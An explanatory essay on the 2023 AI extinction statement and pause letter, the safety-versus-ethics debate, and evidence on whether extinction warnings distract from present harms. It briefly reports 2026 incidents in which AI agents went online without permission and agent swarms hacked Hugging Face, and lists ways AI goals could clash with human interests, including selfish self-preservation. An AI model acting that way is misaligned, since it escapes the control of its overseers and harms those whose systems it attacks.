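# Who Should Speak About AI Extinction Risk, and Whether Bias, Privacy and Misuse Should Come First

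## The 2023 extinction statement and the questions it raised

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI). The *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI researchers and company executives signed it. Critics immediately responded that the warning drew attention away from damage AI systems already do and served the interests of the companies whose leaders had signed. Some also asked why computer scientists should have a special say in what governments do. The dispute has continued since, and it is hard to follow because it combines several disagreements.

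Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers for the New York Times on the day the statement was released. *Dan Hendrycks*, TIME's later profile of the Center's director, gives the number as more than 500. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio topped the list. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. The chief executives who signed included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's staff sorted the signers into "AI Scientists", which included Amodei, and "Other Notable Figures", which included Altman.

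The signers included people from well outside computing, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former UN disarmament chief and a former president of Estonia. Signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

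In a short text above the sentence, the Center wrote that people were already discussing many AI risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, so that each of them would know that the others knew. Dan Hendrycks told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. He had kept it short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign. A list of 30 proposals, he said, would have diluted the message.

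The price of that brevity was vagueness. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence leaves open what the dangers are, how to reduce them and who should do it. For a mechanism, DW's reporters turned to an account by Bengio that the Center had discussed shortly before. He expected AI systems to begin pursuing goals through actions in the real world, and he saw four ways in which those goals could come to clash with human interests:

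- a malicious person instructs a system to do harm;
- the designers specify a goal badly, and the system pursues what they wrote instead of what they meant;
- the system adopts subgoals that serve its assigned target at too great a cost to people;
- something like evolutionary pressure favours systems that act selfishly to survive.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter with specific demands. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts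 to audit. The signers also asked for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that products already on the market were exempt.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. One paragraph raises concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who helped write *Stochastic Parrots*, later became prominent critics of extinction warnings.

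By the Future of Life Institute's own count in *FLI Open Letters*, 31,810 people signed its open letter, including Bengio and Elon Musk. Executives of the major AI companies did not sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). In May, several of them signed a one-sentence statement that named a graver danger, extinction, but did not commit them to any specific action.

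### What the words cover

Extinction risk, in the strict sense, is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes permanent collapse and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is broader still, including disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a pandemic that kills millions. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and wrongful decisions. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt, deceive, spy or attack. Loss of control means AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them.

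These terms describe different aspects of a harm. "Extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad it is, "present" when it happens, and "misuse" and "loss of control" how it comes about. A fraudster who uses AI to clone a voice today is misusing it and causing a present harm. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen is also misusing it, and the result could be a catastrophe or worse. This overlap makes it easy to switch subjects mid-sentence, and people on both sides have done so.

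In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, first applied "existential" to AI-enabled cyberattacks and to bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said these threats demanded global action (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" The question has force because the man's loss may be total, but "existential" here refers to a threat to one patient rather than to humanity.

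The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and, within days, was surprised by the headlines about it. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote, "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is a danger that deserves serious attention but not panic. Nobody knows how many other signers read it that way, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how many experts think AI might kill everyone.

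Hendrycks treated misuse as both an immediate risk and a possible threat to whole societies. In the press release, he listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks, which he contrasted with the threat that future systems could pose to human existence. But when CBS asked him how AI could create society-wide risks, his examples included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

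### Two research communities that overlap

Much of the press coverage in 2023 presented the dispute as one between two camps, AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing catastrophic failure or loss of control of advanced AI, while ethics researchers work mainly on present harms, fairness, accountability and corporate power. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotype of each group in order to challenge it.

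In the caricature, ethics researchers trace AI's harms to prejudice and inequality in society and dismiss recent progress as hype. Safety researchers are caricatured as seeing a technical problem, the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals, and caring about little except extinction. They are also supposed to believe in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available, and longtermism, which the paper loosely defines as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today.

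Bristow and colleagues object, first, that people's views are too varied to sort into two camps. People disagree about whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether anyone can slow a global race, and whether developers should release powerful models openly. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Security professionals, open-source developers and technological accelerationists have positions of their own, and people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI. The two supposed camps also share the view that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

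Even the labels used in this debate are misleading. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it singles out, and calling bias a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon go away.

Bristow and colleagues still find real differences between safety and ethics researchers. Safety researchers generally think that if progress continues, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Safety researchers also tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers tend to prioritise those who are worst off now. Because Bristow and colleagues worked largely from press articles, blogs and social media posts, they can show that mixed positions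 exist but not how common they are. Their published abstract describes "two overlapping communities", which is about as much as that evidence supports.

Some of the overlap appears in the documents of 2023. Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's center for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement. Yi Zeng, who directs a research center for AI ethics and governance, signed both the statement and the pause letter. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group on the ethics side, in its newsletter. These included legal liability for developers and letting humans override automated decisions.

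### The first exchange

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts the public and regulators from concrete ones, such as exploited labour and stolen data. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* similarly argued that such talk distracts from work on mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

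In March, before the statement was published, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had already written that, for someone in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk about AI "serves your marketing strategy". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said the signers were bluffing, though he wrote in an email to Popular Science that most of them meant well.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. In a remark quoted by Popular Science, he said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. The Future of Life Institute had called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" in March. In August, the researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the doomsday risks were real and that present harms needed discussion as well.

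Hendrycks's reply does not fully answer Baker. He spoke about what societies are able to do, while Baker spoke about what the public and regulators do when a frightening headline appears. The reply also doesn't address the marketing charge, which concerns the signers' motives. That is a separate issue, because the sincerity of a warning doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

### Three questions

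The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether warning about extinction takes attention or money away from present harms. Newspapers, surveys, experiments and budgets can provide evidence on this. The second is which harms governments should deal with first. Answering it requires estimates of how likely and how large each harm is and of what anyone can do about it, along with a view of what we owe to people not yet born. The third is who should speak about extinction risk, and on which parts of the subject. That depends on what a person knows, how independent they are and whether they have any mandate to speak for those affected.

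Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose that every front-page story about extinction displaces one about biased hiring software. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten may find that acceptable, while someone who puts it at one in a million will find it outrageous. Even if the warnings took no attention away from present harms, a minister could still put discrimination and privacy first, on the grounds that governments already know how to act on them.

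Who should speak about extinction risk is a separate question from how that risk ranks against others. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability that a future system will wipe out humanity. They ranked other dangers higher because they thought a reckless or malicious person with AI's help was more likely to do harm, and sooner, than an AI acting alone. They also distrusted the executives giving the warning, who they said hoped to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

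A reader could reject their ranking but share their distrust, putting extinction first among AI's dangers while still wanting elected politicians, or scientists with no stake in the industry, to make the case. Conversely, someone who considers extinction remote may want AI researchers to lead the discussion of whether it is possible at all, since few other people can judge the technical side.

In practice, people who agree on one of these questions tend to agree on the others. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. They include the dispute over how much concern for one set of harms takes resources from the other. But that depends on how newsrooms, legislatures and funders behave, so a person's estimate of the danger from rogue AI should not change the answer.

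## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk, to the exclusion of other people's views. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the line about fearmongering in order to answer it.

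Both complaints concern people who gain from the story, but the essay in Noema, published the following month, describes how distraction could happen even if nobody gained. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, and his three co-authors thought that a threat to everyone's life would attract far more attention than its low probability justified.

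They also expected laws written for superintelligence to suit other problems poorly. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help stop an uncontrollable system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They thought that making extinction a priority hinders work on known harms, but not the reverse.

Attention is limited, but extinction warnings may draw it from unrelated subjects, such as tax policy or sport, rather than from biased software or lost privacy. The essay itself says that talk of a rogue superintelligence might make politicians and the public notice AI safety in general, in which case other AI harms might get more attention too. Richards and his co-authors worried that such an emotive subject would backfire, but they had no data showing that it did.

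### Share, amount and what would have happened anyway

People who argue about whether extinction warnings distract from present harms often have different quantities in mind. In an invented example, a country's newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the risks of AI, 60 of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, they publish 300 a month, 120 of them on present harms. The number of articles on present harms has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. A critic of the warnings could correctly cite the drop in share, and a defender the rise in number.

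Whether the share or the number of articles on present harms matters more depends on what is scarce. The share matters more for someone who reads ten articles about AI every month, however many the papers print, because four of them are now on present harms instead of six. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings also has a fixed amount of time to divide. The number matters more for a woman who wants a journalist to look into the software that rejected her loan application, because more reporters now cover AI.

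We can't tell from either figure what effect the warnings had, because we don't know how much newspapers would have printed without them. Suppose new chatbots alone would have raised coverage to 250 articles, with the usual 60% on present harms. There would then have been 150 articles on present harms, so the warnings reduced that number by 30, even though it doubled to 120. If total coverage would otherwise have stayed at 100, the warnings added 60 articles on present harms. Most of the evidence on distraction lacks this comparison.

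### The argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction charge as a formal argument to test it. For the critics' case, it draws on the Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and an article on the views of Timnit Gebru and of Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Most of the seven authors work in philosophy departments, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

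Their first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if existential risk talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead people to neglect present harms.

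Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction contributed to the increase. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT attracted investors and that the rush of development afterwards caused the fear. More investment wouldn't necessarily hurt people who work on present harms either, since some of the money could go to them. This account is plausible, though they didn't test it. The marketing value that Brian Merchant saw in apocalyptic talk could still have had a smaller effect on investment.

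Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and position. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, but they see this as normal behaviour in any profitable industry. The comparison with tobacco, however, answers only half of the complaint in Nature. Wealth may explain why executives get a hearing, but a debate about extinction also lets them speak as experts on the danger, which tobacco executives never could.

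The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues mention Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning officials about safety risks, and they take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. Neither example is very convincing. Pichai was responding to a scandal already in the news, and a company can silence its staff while its chief executive talks about the distant future.

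A better reason to doubt that companies share a strategy of distraction is that, in 2023, some technology executives made the distraction charge themselves while others were warning the public about extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that November that speculative and futuristic predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Noema essay with three others, is a vice president at Google.

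Swoboda and colleagues accept that a company could distract people by talking only about systems that don't exist yet and downplaying the harm that existing ones do. They think this strategy is risky because people who are frightened of AI tend to want more regulation now.

Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These measures show that politicians had not forgotten about present harms, but not whether they would have passed others if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge that the UK's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others.

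The inference from these effects to neglect of present harms is the weakest part of the argument, since it assumes that attention and resources given to one problem are taken from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that these "are not always zero-sum", though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abusive language from training data may not help keep a system under human control, so a laboratory worried mostly about control might spend little on it. They conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. This is a fair assessment of the critics' evidence, but it doesn't show that no distraction occurs.

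Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction also leaves out the Noema essay's point that attention is limited. The four effects they list all work through hype, companies or politicians, but limited attention could draw people away from present harms without any of these. They discuss the essay only for a different argument, that humans will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can kill everyone. An experiment can test whether limited attention has this effect on individual readers.

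### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever comparison happens to support their claim.

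One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them to read like the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

In the first study, participants then rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study. The table shows the average change in ratings among people who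 read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
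| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment raises it because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably appear to be confirmed by chance.

The headlines frightened people a little, raising their ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, whereas they should have fallen if that fear had pushed out other worries. Only the rise in the first study was clearly more than chance.

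Only one result in the experiments looks like distraction. In Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate harms dropped by 0.42 points, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3, with more participants, found a small rise. The 95% range implied by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as the one in Study 2 unlikely. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 2 rated only one. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence that extinction stories distract from immediate harms.

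In every group, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Five headlines evidently aren't enough to change this ranking, though months of coverage might be.

A more serious limitation is that ratings don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but an editor has limited space on the front page. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to a real choice, but they base their argument on the ratings.

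*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also distinguishes between effects on individuals and effects on institutions. The experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but they do not show whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review contrasts these experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can overlook documented social, political, economic and environmental harms.

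### Searches, followers and grants

In December 2023, an AI governance researcher who placed himself closer to the safety side published figures for that year on Google searches, social media followers and grants. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his post when they say that interest in present harms held steady or grew, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent support.

He compared searches before and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023, measuring the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in a topic normally varies. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, "algorithmic bias" by 0.5 and "copyright" by 1.3. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Searches for the AI Now Institute, which works on present harms, rose by 0.9, while those for the Alan Turing Institute fell by 0.2.

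Most of those increases could simply reflect the growing interest in AI after ChatGPT. To separate the two, he assumed a causal model that amounts to this:

interest in a topic = *a* × interest in extinction risk + *b* × interest in AI generally + other causes

Interest in extinction risk depends on interest in AI generally and on other causes. If these other causes are unrelated to the other causes of interest in the topic, *a* measures how interest in extinction risk affects interest in the topic when interest in AI stays the same.

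He estimated *a* at −0.3 for copyright (95% interval −0.4 to −0.1), meaning that interest in copyright fell by 0.3 when interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation. The estimate was +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and +0.4 for Emily Bender, a critic of extinction warnings. For "AI ethics" it was −0.1, with an interval that only just excludes zero. For most of the other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

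The model depends on an assumption that is almost certainly false, as he acknowledged. A single event, such as a company releasing a startling new system, can raise searches for both extinction and the Algorithmic Justice League. Copyright is also a poor measure of concern about AI, because most copyright law has nothing to do with AI. And people may look up Bender because a newspaper quoted her disagreeing with Hinton, without learning anything about biased software.

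The copyright figures are still useful because they show how a rise in attention can hide a loss. Searches rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, but the model implies that they would have risen more without extinction news. Similarly, in the invented newspapers, coverage of present harms doubled, but there would have been 30 more articles without the warnings.

Critics of extinction warnings also gained followers faster on Twitter, now X, during and after that spring. Arvind Narayanan, Meredith Whittaker and Bender each had a sudden jump in followers. The same doubt applies to these gains, since a public quarrel wins followers for both sides.

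The grants are more informative because they pay for actual work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual rate from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

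This makes it hard to argue that extinction warnings quickly deprived such organisations of money. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made before the statement. The figures also show only amounts, so if funding for extinction research grew faster over the same months, work on present harms could have received more money but a smaller share of the total.

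The post also compares AI with environmental policy, where the same question has a longer history. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets the big international summits. Over the past three decades, the share of deaths from air pollution fell in rich and middle-income countries but not in the poorest. Santosh Harish, who works on air quality, didn't think climate change had been a distraction. He said that rich countries turned to it after getting air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But the statistics cannot rule out that deaths would have fallen faster without competition from climate change.

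### What the newspapers printed

In one study of news coverage, existential risks appeared less often than privacy, discrimination or economic risks in articles about AI's negative effects. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control and AI whose goals conflict with human interests, appeared in 7.2% of these articles. Privacy appeared in 13.6%, discrimination in 13.0%, and economic risks, such as lost jobs, in about a quarter.

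Across those 34 months, journalists wrote about privacy almost twice as often as about existential risk. This is rough evidence against the idea that extinction dominated reporting on AI's harms. The classifier scored only 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, although Allaham and colleagues kept only the broad categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had identified. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. A paragraph on an inside page counts the same as a front-page story. Because they pooled the whole period, their figures can't show whether the share for privacy fell when the statement came out.

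*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and uses a classifier that did much better, with a score of 0.90. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction. Articles in this category were mostly about unreliable chatbots in left-leaning outlets and mostly about mass harm or extinction in right-leaning ones. How likely readers are to see an extinction story therefore depends partly on which outlet they read. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

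### A resignation and a summer of hacking

These data all end before the largest wave of extinction coverage. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In the two months before, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went online without permission. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software.

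Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare the two events in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that the hacks produced a "smattering of headlines", "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon later received. They see this as a sign that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They think extinction warnings are sincere but mistaken, and that such warnings make AI less safe.

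Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a count of articles, so "orders of magnitude" is an impression, though they follow the subject closely. Newspapers neglected the hacks in July and August, before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have been the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say the reason is that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Their comparison does show that a prediction of extinction attracts far more attention than an AI system that has broken into something. An editor who has to choose between the two will probably choose the prediction. But KBIA's guide mentions the hacks while explaining the argument about Coxon, so some readers may have learned about the hacks because of him.

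Extinction may also explain less of the coverage than it appears to. Fortune (2026) points out that when Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning in 2023, the public did not object to data centres. In February and March 2026, three trackers found that American opinion on data centres had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Coxon therefore spoke to people who were already angry about something AI companies were doing near their homes. On this account, a present harm helped an extinction warning to spread. The newsletter Interconnects also thinks that Coxon stumbled into a "powder keg", but adds that fear sells because it is the simplest story. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two other causes: safety researchers were ready to talk to reporters, and the public learned that many executives who put a high probability on catastrophe were still racing to build superintelligence.

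Critics in 2026 also made a version of the charge that doesn't depend on bias or privacy being neglected. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe, says the dispute over whether the warnings were honest has overshadowed careful study of the danger itself. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best, and ignored critics or treated them as mere sceptics. That complaint supports the worry in Nature about who gets to speak. But Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher attacking his former employers, not an executive promoting self-regulation.

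Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt that extinction warnings explain why governments neglect other dangers. Since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for the next pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation. If so, governments would neglect many AI harms even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

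### Concern and salience

In the experiments, extinction headlines barely changed how people rated present harms, yet in 2026 one extinction warning drew far more coverage than a real attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between concern and salience helps explain this apparent conflict. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, while salience is how highly they rank it against other issues. For AI, concern is high and salience is very low.

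An October 2025 Gallup poll, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. But *AI as Normal Technology* reports that when Gallup asks Americans to name the most important issue, only about 0.5% choose AI or the advance of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these people are thinking of something fairly mundane, such as a new data centre in their town.

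Hoes and Gilardi's ratings of concern show that fear of extinction doesn't make people less worried about discrimination. But people can stay worried about something without voting, complaining or campaigning over it, so a test of political distraction would have to measure salience.

Extinction warnings can hardly have drawn much public attention away from present AI harms, because those harms had so little to begin with. Almost no voters ranked biased algorithms as their top issue before 2023. AI competes with prices, healthcare and crime for voters' attention, so a warning that pushes it up the list might even help people who campaign about other AI harms, provided that politicians respond with rules that cover both extinction risk and present harms.

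More warnings don't reliably produce more worry about extinction either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The share concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about existential risk. If these figures are right, they count against the idea that such warnings easily dominate public attention.

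Extinction warnings are more likely to crowd out attention to present harms among the few people whose job is to deal with AI: specialist reporters, foundation programme officers, civil servants and some committee members. They have to divide a fixed amount of time between AI's dangers, and a front-page story about extinction can change what a minister asks civil servants to do that week. A committee with time for only one AI bill in a session has to choose which danger it will address, even if its members worry about the others too.

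## What governments did after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

Governments can respond to a warning about AI with attention, proposals or binding law. Attention, such as a speech or a summit, takes the least effort. Proposals, such as a bill or a plan for a new agency, take more. Binding law is the rarest response and the only one that companies can't safely ignore.

The 2023 statement hindered action on present harms if concern about extinction was part of the reason a government dropped, weakened or delayed a measure on bias, privacy or fraud. It helped if such a measure passed because of that concern. The order of events alone can't prove either. It also matters whether a plan already existed on 30 May 2023, what reasons officials gave, and whether economic competition or lobbying would have led to the same decision.

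### The first official reactions

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, responded to the statement on Twitter within days, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June 2023 he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify in public, but Sunak was already interested in the subject. In April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May he had met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and his office mentioned existential threats in its account of the meeting.

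Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, then urged legislators to adopt the EU's AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, mainly to deal with present harms from software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. So she used the extinction warning to press for action on present harms rather than to distract from them. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers, which is closer to the race between countries that Nature's editors had feared.

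### The American executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any model then known. They also had to share their safety test results. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry.

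The same order dealt with discrimination and privacy. Biden told agencies to give landlords, federal contractors and benefits programmes guidance on how to avoid discriminating through algorithms, and to review the personal data they bought from brokers. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave federal agencies until that December to assess any AI system that affected people's rights, or stop using it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called Biden's order "quite comprehensive".

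In October 2022, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered discrimination, privacy and the right to deal with a human being but had no rules for frontier models. A year later, the White House had introduced such rules and given protections against discrimination and privacy violations more legal force. This rough comparison suggests that extinction warnings had not pushed present harms off the president's agenda.

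The statement was one of several possible reasons for the new rules. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two documents, and seven companies had made voluntary promises on safety testing in July. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told reporters that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

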